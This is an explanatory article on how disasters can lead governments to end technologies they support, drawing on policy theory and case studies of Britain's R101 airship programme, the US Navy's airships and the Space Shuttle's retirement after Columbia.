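# Accidents and disasters as triggers for ending state-backed technologies

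## How a disaster can end a technology a government supports

A *state-backed technology* is one that exists at its present scale because a government owns, pays for, licenses or promotes it. Examples include nuclear power, crewed spaceflight, large dams and military aircraft. Governments occasionally give up such a technology after a disaster. Britain abandoned its large airships after the R101 crashed in 1930, and the United States retired the Space Shuttle after losing Columbia in 2003. New York gave up the finished Shoreham nuclear plant after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, and Germany set final closing dates for all its reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Some people who work on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) expect a similar effect from a "warning shot", an AI incident that reveals a larger danger while leaving time to act. Since 2026 they have argued over the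 incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face.

Accidents are common, but they rarely lead a government to end a technology it supports, even when many people die. In August 1975 the Banqiao dam in central China collapsed after heavy rain from a typhoon, and even the lowest estimates put the dead in the tens of thousands. China went on to build more large dams than any other country. A crash or leak usually leads to an inquiry, a list of repairs and a return to service.

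DeLeon (1977), in *A theory of termination in the policy process*, observed that scholars had hardly studied the ending of public programmes, largely because people find it so unpalatable and politicians find it so difficult that there are few cases to study. He thought the remedy was for agencies to have good reasons of their own to evaluate their programmes and close the deficient ones. A disaster puts pressure on an agency from outside, whether or not it has such reasons.

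Stegmaier, Kuhlmann and Visser (2014) hold in *The discontinuation of socio-technical systems as a governance problem* that organisations abandon technologies more often than one would expect, and mention NASA's long record of stopping systems before or after start-up. But dropping a project early, when few people depend on it, is a much smaller step than ending one that already has a workforce, suppliers and users.

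Governments can act against a technology without ending it. *Killing the coal*, a study of how governments discontinue coal power, describes measures ranging from control, restriction and reduction to a phase-out or a ban. A *termination* is a binding decision to end a programme or stop using a technology. A *phase-out* is a termination carried out over years on a fixed timetable. A *moratorium* is a temporary stop, usually during a review. In the first week it often looks like a termination, for example when a fleet of aircraft is grounded with no end date.

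### The state as owner, funder and licensor

How a government stops a technology depends on how it came to support it.

When a state owns a technology, a minister can cancel the programme or a space agency can retire its vehicles, and no outside company has a right to carry on. The difficulty lies inside the government, because the agency that runs the programme employs people whose careers depend on it and often supplies the minister's technical advice.

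A state can stop a technology it funds by withholding the money. Where a legislature votes on funding every year, this may be the least conspicuous method, since the programme's funding ends if its supporters lose a single annual vote. But the legislature can easily restore the money in the next budget, and a developer with other customers may not need it.

Ending a technology is hardest for a state that licenses it. A company has built a plant, usually with its own or its customers' money, on the understanding that the plant may operate if it meets the rules. To stop it, officials must refuse or withdraw permission, or the legislature must change the law, and the owner may sue for compensation. Refusing a plant that has never run is easier than closing one that has run safely for twenty years. Permission may also depend on several bodies, such as a national regulator, a regional government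 and a county that has to approve an emergency plan. Each is a *veto point*, a person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a technology or to block its termination.

A government can also stop a technology it neither owns nor funds by restricting what companies may sell. Stegmaier and his co-authors trace how the European Union phased out the incandescent light bulb this way, starting with ordinary 100-watt bulbs in 2009 and lowering the permitted wattage in steps until September 2012. No accident prompted the phase-out; the argument was about wasted energy. Efficient lamps were already in the shops, and the European lamp makers' federation had considered proposing a phase-out before any regulation existed.

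The roles overlap in practice. One government may own the utility, fund the reactor research and appoint the regulator, so "the state decided to stop" can describe a single decision or several decisions made by people who disagree.

### Problems, proposals and politics

The standard account of why governments act when they do comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, who published it in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, it has three more or less independent streams. The problem stream contains the matters that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream contains proposals, which people inside and outside government develop whether or not anyone is asking for them. The politics stream contains the public mood and other political conditions that make action easier or harder. Occasionally a recognised problem,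 a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide for a short time, which Kingdon called a *policy window*. Action is more likely if there is also a *policy entrepreneur*, someone who has spent years on a proposal and can persuade others that it solves the current problem.

Suppose a car hits a child at a crossing outside a school. Parents in the town have asked for traffic lights for years, an engineer has already drawn up a costed design, and the council faces an election in May. The council installs the lights by summer. In the next town, a car hits a child at a similar crossing and a similar crowd comes to the council meeting, but nobody has a design and the council has already spent the year's money. The council promises a study, and by the time it is finished, residents have moved on to another issue.

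Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a solution has to exist in advance, because attention often shifts to another problem before anyone can work out options from scratch. They add that many windows of opportunity open and most close unused. For a technology that a government already supports, the solution is a plan for doing without it, which is much harder to prepare than a plan for a small change such as installing traffic lights. A disaster creates the problem overnight and may shift the politics for a few weeks, but it does not produce the plan.

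Kingdon's account does less well at explaining why policy can go unchanged for decades. To explain this, Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) draws on Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who argued in 1993 that stable "policy monopolies" control both how people define an issue and who gets a say in it. A technology with one expert agency, a few contractors and a friendly legislative committee fits that description well. While the monopoly holds, engineers handle accidents as technical problems. An accident serious enough to involve governors, courts and voters may break the monopoly, and the debate can then shift to whether to have the technology at all.

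DeLeo and colleagues report that researchers have since extended Kingdon's framework from agenda-setting to later stages, including termination. They also report that the main criticism of the framework is that scholars who use its vocabulary do not share definitions or measure the streams consistently. This is a problem for historical work, because once a government has acted, a historian can nearly always find a window that must have been open. The three streams are a useful list of what to look for in the record before a disaster, but rather weak proof that the disaster mattered.

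*After Disaster*, by the political scientist Thomas Birkland, compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents to explain why some focusing events change policy and others do not. Birkland defines a *focusing event* as a sudden, harmful event that officials and the public learn of at about the same time and that puts an issue on the agenda. The timing matters because an agency that hears of a problem before the public does has time to prepare its explanation. Later evidence suggests that focusing events often draw attention without leading to the expected new policy.

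*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the progress of 85 countries in reducing disaster risk. Governments had scored themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities under a United Nations framework, and the study compared each country's average score for 2007–2011 with its average for 2011–2015. Countries that had suffered more or worse natural disasters than their own history would predict did not report greater improvement than the others. The correlation was very weak and slightly negative, although 63 of the 85 countries reported some progress. Chile and Japan both took economic losses far above their norm in the earlier period. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest gain, while Japan, which had just been through the earthquake and tsunami of March 2011, reported no change.

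Those scores come from the governments themselves, and they measure general preparedness, so a decision about a single technology might not affect them. A government also cannot end earthquakes the way it can end its support for a technology. Still, the result weakens the idea that bigger disasters produce bigger reforms.

Research on gun law in the United States shows more closely how attention after a disaster affects policy. Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, found that a single mass shooting leads legislators in that state to introduce 15 per cent more firearm bills over the following year, and more still when the press covers it heavily. They found no significant effect on the passage of laws that tighten restrictions, but where Republicans controlled the legislature, the number of laws that loosened restrictions doubled. The shootings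 therefore created opportunities to change the law, and the party in power determined the direction of the change. Similarly, a crash could leave a technology with a larger budget, for safety equipment or a better model, an outcome that is easy to miss when looking only for cancellations.

### Triggers, causes and missing cases

A *trigger* is an event that sets the time of a decision, whether or not it is the main reason for it. In the example of the town that got its traffic lights, the newspaper would run the same story whether the accident was the main reason for the lights or only affected when they were installed. If the council had already approved the money and planned to start work in September, the accident brought the lights forward by a few months, and years of petitions were the main reason for them. If the council had rejected the lights twice and had no intention of voting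 again, the accident was a much more important cause.

Judging how much a disaster contributed to a technology's end means estimating what would probably have happened without it, and when. A good estimate includes a rough date and some indication of how certain that date is. The programme might have run for another thirty years, or for five, or the government might have cancelled it that same winter for lack of money. A disaster can even postpone the end, because a government that has just paid for repairs can cite that spending as a reason to use the repaired machine.

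Counterfactual reasoning can be misused. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", imagined histories that support the writer's preferred interpretation or politics, and argues that historians need rules for judging them. The most useful check is documents from before the disaster, such as budgets, planned retirement dates, records of close votes, audit reports and party platforms. Ministers' later statements deserve less weight, because a minister who already wanted to end an expensive programme gains by blaming the disaster, and one who reversed course in a hurry gains by claiming to have had earlier doubts.

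A second problem is that people remember the famous cases because the technology ended, and careful work on any single case will not correct for this. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, the political scientist Barbara Geddes showed how choosing cases by their outcome can distort conclusions. Scholars who want to explain revolutions, for example, tend to study revolutions, and so miss the countries where the supposed causes were present but no revolution happened. Geddes tested the arguments of three well-known and highly regarded studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time.

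Many technologies have survived rising costs, worried neighbours, a divided cabinet and a terrible accident, so a reader who studies only cancelled ones may wrongly conclude that this combination is fatal. Each ending therefore needs to be compared with a case in which a similar disaster did not end the technology. That case may be the same programme, if it survived an earlier accident, or another country that knew about the same accident and kept running similar machines. According to *Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in qualitative research, arguments about this bias often stall because the two sides disagree over what the outcome is and which cases belong in the comparison. That is one reason to keep to the narrow sense of termination, which excludes moratoria and safety reforms. A handful of comparisons can show which explanations fail, but not how often disasters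 end technologies.

### Five questions

The comparison works only if one puts the same questions to the technologies that ended and to the ones that survived. Five matter most.

1. Was ending it already proposed? This is the drawing in the drawer. A bill, a campaign promise or a planned retirement date from before the disaster is evidence that a proposal was ready, and it also helps with the "what if" test.

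2. Who had the legal power to stop it? An owner can give an order, a funder can withhold money, and a licensor needs a lawful ground that will survive in court. Veto points work in both directions. A county that refuses to cooperate can keep a plant shut, and a single chamber of a legislature can keep a programme alive.

3. What would replace it, and who would pay? The light bulb went easily because the substitute was already on sale and the change cost governments little. Where there is no substitute, ending the technology means giving up whatever it did. The bill may include compensation and lost jobs, as well as care for what remains. Stegmaier and colleagues point out that nuclear waste needs looking after once the plants have closed, and that the work of ending a system can outlast the system.

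4. Who defended it? Koretsky, Stegmaier and colleagues, who edited a book on technologies in decline, expect resistance from powerful incumbent firms and also from vulnerable communities that stand to lose a great deal. If the defenders are few or divided, or have found something better to do, a disaster may be enough to finish a technology that was already weak.

5. How long did the decision take, and did it last? A government that decides within days has probably drawn on an existing plan, or else has acted without one, and the two can look alike for years. A *reversal* is a later decision to undo a termination or weaken it. Koretsky and colleagues write of "zombie" technologies that strong interests try to push back into the market, and they give the revival of coal power as an example. The political scientist Eric Patashnik, whose work on why reforms last the IBM Center for The Business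 of Government has summarised, argues that a law survives when it breaks up old alliances of interest groups and new ones form around it. By that measure a phase-out is safest once the engineers have retired, the suppliers have moved to other work and somebody is making money from the replacement.

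## Britain's airship programme after the R101 crash

Britain's airships are the simplest case, because the government owned both ships and the works that maintained them, and no regular passengers or shippers yet depended on them. Ministers could end the programme by stopping its funding, and they did so in August 1931, ten months after R101 crashed. Three months earlier, the prime minister had told the House of Commons that the government meant to keep and continue flying its other airship, R100.

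### The Imperial Airship Scheme

A rigid airship had a fabric-covered metal frame with bags of hydrogen or helium inside for lift. In the early 1920s, airships looked better than aeroplanes for long journeys. Davison explains in *The R.101 story* (2015), a history drawn largely from archive papers, that aeroplanes could fly only 300 to 500 miles, by day and with unreliable engines. In *Flight Testing the Titanic* (2014), Gratton counts 239 people who had crossed the Atlantic by airship by the end of 1929, with no failed attempts. Of 27 attempts by aeroplane, 16 had failed, killing 21 people.

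Britain had already given up airships once. In 1921 the airship R38 broke up over the River Humber on a test flight, killing its designer and many of the country's airship experts, and the government ran the programme down. Sir Samuel Hoare, who became air minister the following year, later recalled that the staff had scattered and nearly all the stations had been scrapped. In May 1924 the first Labour Cabinet started again with the Imperial Airship Scheme, which was meant to carry passengers and mail to India, Canada and eventually Australia. Its chief sponsor was the new air minister, Lord Thomson.

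The scheme called for two prototypes to one specification. Each would hold five million cubic feet of hydrogen, carry up to 100 passengers and reach India with a single stop in Egypt. The Air Ministry's Royal Airship Works at Cardington, in Bedfordshire, designed R101 with instructions to innovate. A subsidiary of the engineering firm Vickers built R100 for a fixed price to a more conventional design. The programme, including overseas mooring masts and a study of the weather on the route to India, cost £2,350,000, according to *Statement by the Prime Minister*, the Hansard record of a Commons debate on 14 May 1931.

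R100 and R101 both first flew in late 1929, about three years late, and both were too heavy. R101's designers had hoped it could carry 60 tons beyond its own weight, but it could carry only 35, and fuel for the first leg to Egypt would take 25 of those. In January 1930 the chief designer, Vincent Richmond, wrote that a ship of this size could not carry 100 passengers on 2,500-mile journeys to the East all year round. His team let out the wiring around the gasbags to make room for more hydrogen, then cut the ship in two and inserted an extra section. R100, meanwhile, flew to Montreal and back in July and August 1930.

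### The last flight and the Simon inquiry

R101 left Cardington for India on the evening of 4 October 1930 with Thomson aboard. He hoped to return in time to describe the journey to the Empire's prime ministers, who were meeting in London at the Imperial Conference. Since being rebuilt, the ship had made one trial flight of about 16 hours, during which a faulty oil cooler prevented the planned run at full speed. The forecast was for winds of 20 to 30 knots over northern France, but R101 met winds of 50 knots or more.

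The National Archives' *Extract from the Report of the R.101 Inquiry* gives the official account of the airship's last minutes. Shortly after two in the morning, near Beauvais, the ship went into a steep dive that lasted perhaps half a minute. It levelled out briefly, dived again, struck the ground nose first and burst into flames. The chief coxswain had just enough time to go aft and warn the sleeping crew, "We are down, lads." Of the 54 people aboard, 48 died, including Thomson, Richmond, the director of civil aviation and most of the senior staff at Cardington.

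Sir John Simon, a lawyer and member of Parliament, led the public inquiry with two expert assessors. It heard 42 witnesses in ten days, commissioned calculations and wind-tunnel tests, and reported in March 1931. The court concluded that the ship had suddenly lost gas from one or more of its forward bags, probably after the outer cover tore near the nose. The Spectator's *The R101 Report* (1931) praised the court for reaching this conclusion by elimination, and the press generally received the report well.

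The court found that R101 would not have left that evening if reasons of public policy had not made the journey seem highly desirable. It had heard evidence on both sides. *Loss of the R101*, a cable in New Zealand's Papers Past newspaper archive, quotes a minute put in evidence in which Thomson, the minister, accepted a delay in altering the ship but insisted that the India programme stand, "as I have made my plans accordingly". In another press report, kept by the National Library of New Zealand, Thomson told Wing Commander Reginald Colmore, the director of airship development, not to let the minister's eagerness to leave affect his judgement. One witness thought that the sitting of the Conference had biased the officers' agreement to leave, according to a report in Papers Past. A Cardington colleague testified that Colmore had refused to take risks on the way home even under pressure from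 Thomson, and had asked for an aeroplane to be ready to bring the minister back by 20 October, according to the National Library of New Zealand.

Colmore died in the crash too, so nobody could ask him how free he had felt to refuse. The private notes of one assessor, the aviator John Moore-Brabazon, were much blunter than the published report. Davison found that his list of what to blame began with "Subordination of technical problems to political pressure". He also thought nobody at the Air Ministry was strong enough to veto a project that was politically attractive but not technically ready. The treatment of an inspector named McWade supports this view. In July 1930 McWade reported that the gasbags were rubbing against the frame at thousands of points and declined to recommend a further permit to fly. His superiors overruled him and relied on padding, which seems to have reduced the leaks.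 Thomson evidently never ordered anyone to take off in bad weather, but he had made the date very important, and the officials under him had little power to change it.

These findings concerned one ship and one flight, and the inquiry was not asked to recommend what Britain should do about airships. Simon told the Commons that the disaster "did not disprove the case for airships". Hoare, by then in opposition, read the report as showing no inherent obstacle to developing airships.

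### Why R100 went too

The Air Ministry grounded R100 after the crash and kept it in its shed. On 6 May 1931 a junior minister said the government was postponing its decision until the Committee on National Expenditure had reported (Hansard, 1931). The committee, made up of outsiders, was looking for cuts across all of government.

Eight days later the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, a close friend of Thomson, set out three courses without waiting for its full report. Britain could resume building, which he thought nobody in the House would support. It could scrap everything and spend about £20,000 a year keeping up with foreign work. Or it could build no new airships but make R100 fit to fly again as a research ship, which would cost £120,000 in the first year and up to £140,000 a year after that. Allowing for unemployment pay to the Cardington staff, MacDonald estimated that scrapping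 everything would save a net £80,000 to £90,000 in the following year.

He told the House that the committee favoured scrapping R100 on purely financial grounds, but that the government had decided to keep it. Keeping the ship would let engineers check at full scale what they had learned from models, and would hold together a small group of people who knew how to build and handle airships. Hoare and Simon spoke in support. Hoare had been air minister for most of the 1920s and remembered what it had cost to start again from nothing. Simon quoted Hoare's statement to the 1926 Imperial Conference that with two ships a "purely accidental failure of one ship should not terminate the whole programme".

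The arrangement lasted about three months. The expenditure committee's report, published at the end of July, forecast a budget deficit of £120 million and proposed deep cuts. A run on the pound followed, and in late August the Labour government collapsed over cuts to unemployment benefit. That month the Cabinet also abandoned airship development and kept Cardington only to monitor airship work abroad. In December workmen broke up R100, and the government sold the remains for less than £600.

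MacDonald had admitted that R100's outer cover was in very bad condition, and officials had already ruled the ship out for the tropics because they feared a fire with its petrol engines. It had never had enough lift for a paying service. Once ministers had decided to build no successor, its main use was to train people for an industry that might never exist, which was hard to defend while the Cabinet was arguing over unemployment benefit.

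### How much the crash decided

The crash stopped new airship construction at once. By the time MacDonald spoke in May, the workforce at Cardington had fallen from 860 to 380, and no party wanted another large ship. After seven months of reflection, and with the inquiry's report available, ministers chose to keep the research programme, but the financial crisis then ended it.

It is hard to say what would have happened if R101 had reached India, but papers from before the crash show that the programme's future was already in doubt. In January 1929 Sir John Higgins, the senior officer responsible for it, advised the air minister to close it down and cut the losses if further flying showed no reasonable prospect of success. In May 1930 a member of Parliament asked for an assurance that the government would spend no more on "these costly and useless machines", and the junior air minister replied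 that policy was still undecided (Hansard, 1930). According to an official note from that summer, no decision was expected until after the Imperial Conference.

Other evidence suggests that Britain would have built more airships. Peter Masefield, who wrote a history of R101, said the responsible finance officer had told him that money was about to come through for a larger successor, R102. Masefield also said he had found a note of the sum for the 1931–32 financial year. The note is the better evidence, because the officer was speaking decades later to a historian sympathetic to the Cardington team. It shows that officials had planned for R102, but not that the plan would have survived the summer of 1931. A Cabinet that could not find £120,000 to fly a ship it already owned would probably have postponed a bigger one.

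The physics of lift also made the next ship expensive. Simon explained to the Commons that doubling a golf ball's diameter multiplies its surface by four and its volume by eight. An airship's lift depends on its volume, while much of its weight grows more slowly, so a ship that cannot carry enough has to be made larger. R100 and R101 were already among the biggest aircraft ever built. Simon also noted that the ships cruised at about 63 knots and could meet winds of the same speed.

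The programme lost its best advocate when Thomson died. Davison believes that without him the scheme might never have started and would certainly have faced cuts as the recession approached. But the Air Ministry would probably have lost him within a year anyway, since he was the favourite to become viceroy of India, a post that changed hands in April 1931, and Labour left office that August. Airships also still had support after his death, as the prime minister argued for R100.

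Aeroplanes had little to do with the decision. MacDonald did not mention them in his statement, although Imperial Airways, the state-subsidised airline, had been running a weekly service to Karachi since 1929. They do more to explain why Britain never returned to airships. MacDonald had proposed reviewing the research programme after three or four years, in 1934 or 1935. Two or three years later, Imperial Airways was putting large flying boats on the Empire routes, and the burning of the German airship Hindenburg in 1937 had put the public off hydrogen.

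The loss of so many experts may not fully explain why Britain's airship programme ended permanently, though it is often given as the reason. A witness told a US congressional inquiry in 1933 that Britain could hardly start again because the R101 crash had killed almost everyone there who knew about airships. But the R38 crash had also killed that airship's designer and many specialists, and Britain had resumed its programme within three years. By 1934 airships also had a serious rival over long distances, which they had not had in 1924.

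On this evidence, the crash triggered the end of new airship building perhaps a year before the budget would have stopped it. A successful flight to India might have kept plans for R102 going longer, but the existing ships would still have had too little lift, and the government's finances would have been just as bad.

### The US Navy's airships

The United States Navy's airships lasted through worse losses. After losing the Shenandoah in a storm in 1925, the Navy ordered two much larger ships, the Akron and the Macon. Both used helium, which does not burn, and carried small aeroplanes for scouting at sea. On 4 April 1933 the Akron flew low into bad weather off New Jersey and hit the water. The crew had no life jackets, and 73 of the 76 people aboard died. The dead included Rear Admiral William Moffett, the head of naval aviation and the airships' strongest supporter.

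The US Navy continued its large airship programme after the Akron crashed in April 1933, although Gratton writes that the accident ended American involvement with such ships. The crash killed more people than R101 had, including the programme's chief sponsor, but the Navy had already paid for a new ship, the Macon, and had a military purpose for it. The Macon first flew less than three weeks after the crash, and the Navy supplied it with life jackets. In February 1935 it failed structurally in a storm off California and came down in the sea, and all but two of the crew survived. The Navy never built another large rigid airship, but it flew blimps, which have no rigid frame, until the early 1960s.

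## The Space Shuttle after Challenger and Columbia

The United States responded differently to its two fatal Space Shuttle accidents. After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the government paid for a replacement and resumed flights. After Columbia broke up in February 2003, the government set a date for retiring the whole fleet. The same agency ran the same vehicle both times, and each accident killed all seven crew members, so the size of the disaster cannot explain the difference.

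The Space Shuttle, run by the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA), the American civilian space agency, carried crew and cargo in a winged orbiter. The orbiter launched on the side of a large fuel tank, with help from two solid-fuel booster rockets, and glided back to a runway. President Richard Nixon approved the Shuttle in 1972, and it first flew in 1981. NASA had promised cheap and frequent flights, and by the early 1980s the government planned to use the Shuttle to launch nearly all American satellites. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the government also decided in 1972 to fund no other new technology for reaching orbit, and kept to that policy for more than 20 years.

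### What changed after Challenger

Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the Shuttle's 25th flight, on 28 January 1986. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the boosters, where cold weather had stiffened the rubber seals. A presidential commission investigated the causes for four months. NASA redesigned the joint and grounded the fleet for 32 months, until September 1988.

In August 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that NASA would build a new orbiter. Congress readily found more than a billion dollars for it, according to Asner and Garber's *Origins of 21st-Century Space Travel*, a NASA history based on interviews and internal papers. The orbiter, Endeavour, first flew in 1992.

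The government did end three of the Shuttle's uses. In June NASA cancelled Shuttle-Centaur, a hydrogen-fuelled rocket stage that astronauts would have released from the cargo bay to send probes to the planets. Reagan's August announcement ended NASA's launches of commercial satellites. The Air Force mothballed a new Shuttle launch site at Vandenberg, on the California coast, before any Shuttle had launched from it. It had spent some $3 billion on the site, which it gave up for good in 1989.

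All three uses that the Shuttle lost after Challenger had critics before the accident, and customers could get the same work done in another way. Private rocket companies complained that NASA's subsidised prices left them no business. The Air Force did not want to depend on one vehicle and had ordered its own large rocket in 1985. Astronauts disliked the idea of flying with tons of liquid hydrogen in the cargo bay, and NASA later sent its Galileo probe to Jupiter with a smaller solid-fuel stage and a longer route. The Shuttle kept the jobs of carrying astronauts and building the space station that Reagan had proposed in 1984, because the country had no other way to do either.

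### Plans made before Columbia

The Shuttle's 113th flight ended on 1 February 2003, when Columbia broke apart over Texas about 15 minutes before its scheduled landing. During the launch 16 days earlier, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the hole and burned through the structure inside.

When Columbia was lost in 2003, NASA intended to fly the Shuttle for another 17 years. It had previously planned to retire the Shuttle in 2012, according to *The decision to retire the Space Shuttle*, an article in The Space Review by Dwayne Day, a researcher on the accident investigation. In 2001, NASA cancelled X-33, an experimental craft meant to lead to a successor. Officials then moved the retirement date to 2020, and in 2002 they commissioned a study of what flying that long would require. Day's group found that NASA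 had moved the date several times, always according to progress on a successor and never mainly because of the orbiters' condition.

In 1999 NASA set up a small team to work out how astronauts might travel beyond low Earth orbit, the region a few hundred miles up where the Shuttle flew. In 2002 two White House officials, Gil Klinger of the National Security Council and Brett Alexander of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, began discussing a new mission for NASA. They thought the centenary of powered flight, in December 2003, would be a good moment to announce one, though Klinger doubted that the president would approve a major change any time soon. In early 2003 the people with the power to adopt such proposals were busy with terrorism and the coming war in Iraq.

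### Eleven months in the White House

Officials first argued over whether Americans should keep flying in space at all. Sean O'Keefe, the head of NASA, feared that the administration might break up the agency, and some people in the White House favoured sending only robots. President George W. Bush told mourners in Houston on 4 February that the flights would continue, and Vice President Dick Cheney said much the same at another memorial service two days later. They had ruled out ending human spaceflight before anyone had worked out what that would cost or save. Alexander carried copies of both speeches and produced them whenever his superiors expressed doubts.

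In May a group that Alexander had brought together wrote a paper calling for a much safer replacement for the Shuttle by 2010. One of his superiors skimmed it and complained that it was "exactly what we don't need". Meanwhile the staff of Steve Isakowitz, NASA's comptroller, estimated that a return to the Moon would cost $50 billion to $70 billion. By his calculations, NASA could afford this only if it gradually stopped spending on the Shuttle and on the International Space Station, which Shuttle crews were still assembling. On 19 May he told O'Keefe that the accident had opened a "brief window" for a new goal, an idea similar to Kingdon's policy window. O'Keefe backed the plan but did not want NASA to appear to exploit the deaths.

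On 26 June Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, asked people from NASA and the White House to work together on options. They soon agreed that the Shuttle should return to flight, finish the station and then retire. They had put this in a draft paper by 9 July, seven weeks before the accident investigators published their report. The group noted that only three orbiters remained and that losing another would cripple both the Shuttle and station programmes. It also believed that NASA could not afford any large new project unless it cut back one or both of them.

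The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported on 26 August. Some of its staff had at first thought the Shuttle should never fly again, but that view had faded by the time they began writing. The Board called the Shuttle "not inherently unsafe" and accepted that NASA might need to fly it for another decade or more. But it wanted a replacement for carrying people as soon as possible, because the Shuttle's design was risky, some parts were obsolete and the fleet was ageing. It blamed the lack of a replacement on "a failure of national leadership". Since the 1970s no president or Congress had given NASA a mission that would justify the expense, and NASA had kept relying on technical breakthroughs that never came.

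The Board also recommended that NASA recertify the Shuttle before flying it past 2010. Recertification meant checking the vehicle at every level, from materials to complete systems, to show that it was safe to use beyond its original design life.

By September the National Security Council was running the discussions, and on the 25th senior officials heard five proposals. The most drastic, "Mars in Our Lifetime", came from the Office of Management and Budget. NASA would end the Shuttle at once without returning it to flight, pull out of the station and spend the savings on sending people to Mars, perhaps by 2020. The budget office admitted that Congress would be hard to persuade. Contractors and foreign partners would suffer, and the country might have nobody in space for a decade or more. A second proposal from the same office would have kept the Shuttle until the station was complete, as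 would one from the White House science office. The Council of Economic Advisers wanted private companies to bid for flights to the station. NASA proposed to build on its existing programmes and asked for an extra $3 billion to $6 billion a year. In a later version it gave 2012 as the earliest date for retiring the Shuttle.

None of these proposals kept the Shuttle indefinitely, and by the autumn officials were mainly arguing about dates and money. In October Isakowitz drew up a cheaper plan that would retire the Shuttle in 2008. Much of the argument concerned "the gap", the time between the last Shuttle flight and the first flight of a successor. At a meeting on 29 October, O'Keefe and Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, argued that a gap would make the United States dependent on Russia's Soyuz capsules and weaken its position in other negotiations. The officials at the meeting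 opposed a gap. Staff drew up budget options for the next meeting, ranging from a cut of $4.9 billion over five years to an increase of $18.2 billion. Only the largest increase would have closed the gap.

On 25 November Card called O'Keefe to say the bargaining was over. NASA would get about $1 billion in new money over five years and would have to find the rest, about $11 billion, in its existing budget. O'Keefe's chief of staff wrote in his notes that NASA had an agreed vision "but not even a bake sale to pay for it". Isakowitz and a few colleagues worked through Thanksgiving to make the figures fit. They cut early spending on the new crew vehicle, although this would raise its total cost.

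Bush heard the plan on 19 December. He questioned relying on Russian craft, which he assumed were less safe, but let the matter drop after Card told him that the Russians had the better safety record. Officials then spent several days arguing over one phrase in the formal directive. The budget office wanted the Shuttle retired "not later than" 2010, because the plan depended on the money that retirement would free. NASA wanted a flexible date, so that a deadline would not push managers into taking risks. O'Keefe won the point for NASA in a telephone call on 23 December, and the directive described retirement as "planned for the end of this decade".

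On 14 January 2004, President Bush announced that the Shuttle would retire in 2010 after completing the International Space Station (*Remarks at the National Aeronautics and Space Administration*, 2004). A new craft would carry its first crew by 2014, and astronauts would return to the Moon by 2020. The plan became known as the Vision for Space Exploration. Even if it stayed on schedule, the United States could go four years without a crewed spacecraft of its own. The astronaut who introduced Bush from the station had travelled there on a Soyuz because the Shuttle was still grounded.

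### Why 2010

The 2010 limit was based on the space station's construction schedule, not on a forecast of when the orbiters would wear out. As Day explains in The Space Review, Board members expected Shuttle flights to resume in 2004 or early 2005 and to finish the station by 2008 or 2009, which left about a year to spare.

The Board meant the recertification rule to force a decision, because NASA had kept extending the Shuttle's life without a formal review. Some members expected the rule to lead to retirement because they doubted that NASA could carry out the work. The rule did lead O'Keefe to favor retirement. On 6 November he argued that recertification would take several years and cost about $3 billion, and that NASA would do better to spend the money on a successor. The Board had allowed NASA to fly the Shuttle after 2010 if it was recertified, although Asner and Garber write in their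 account of the meeting that the Board had recommended retirement by then.

Cost mattered as much as the schedule. NASA's *Impacts of Shuttle Extension* (2009) puts the Shuttle's cost at more than $3 billion in each year from 2006 to 2008. It estimates that three flights a year would cost about $2.7 billion, compared with the $2.9 billion budgeted for five flights in 2009. Most of the money went to keeping factories, launch pads and skilled staff ready, so flying less often would have saved little, and NASA could free a large sum only by retiring the Shuttle.

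The plan took $11 billion from NASA's existing five-year budget of $86 billion. Most of this would come from retiring the Shuttle, and much of the rest from space and Earth science. But the largest savings would arrive only after the Shuttle's last flight. Until then, NASA had to keep paying for the Shuttle and develop the new craft with whatever money was left. Without a much bigger budget, a gap between the two was almost unavoidable.

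### How dangerous the remaining flights were

By February 2003 the Shuttle had suffered two losses in 113 flights, a rate of about 1.8 per cent per flight. NASA flew it 22 more times. If each of those flights carried the same independent risk, the chance that all 22 would return safely was (1 − 2/113)²², or about 68 per cent. On that assumption, the government accepted about a 32 per cent chance of losing at least one more crew in order to finish the International Space Station.

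Two accidents are too few to estimate the Shuttle's accident rate precisely, and the record is consistent with a true risk of anywhere between roughly 0.2 and 6 per cent per flight. After Columbia, NASA also reduced the shedding of foam, had crews inspect the heat shield in orbit, and made plans for repair or rescue if they found damage.

After Challenger, the National Research Council found that NASA relied too heavily on qualitative judgements of risk and urged it to calculate probabilities, according to *Space Shuttle*, a 1996 review by GAO, Congress's auditors. The method that grew out of this criticism, probabilistic risk assessment, estimates how often each part or procedure will fail and combines the results. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at 1 in 85 per flight, with a likely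 range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123. An earlier version, which did not count the improvements made after Columbia, gave 1 in 67. The table applies each rate to the 22 remaining flights.

| Estimate | Risk per flight | Chance of at least one loss in 22 flights |
|---|---|---|
| Accident record to February 2003 | 2 in 113 | 32% |
| NASA's earlier estimate | 1 in 67 | 28% |
| NASA's 2009 estimate | 1 in 85 | 23% |
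| 2009 estimate, upper end of range | 1 in 59 | 31% |
| 2009 estimate, lower end of range | 1 in 123 | 16% |

Even the most favourable of these figures is about the chance of rolling a six with one die.

The early flights were probably far more dangerous. A news report reposted on collectSPACE, a space history website, describes a later NASA study that put the risk of losing the shuttle at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which was Challenger's. Managers at the time believed it was 1 in 100,000. At the study's rates, NASA had only about a 7 per cent chance of completing the first 24 flights without a loss. Either NASA was very lucky or the study somewhat overstates the danger.

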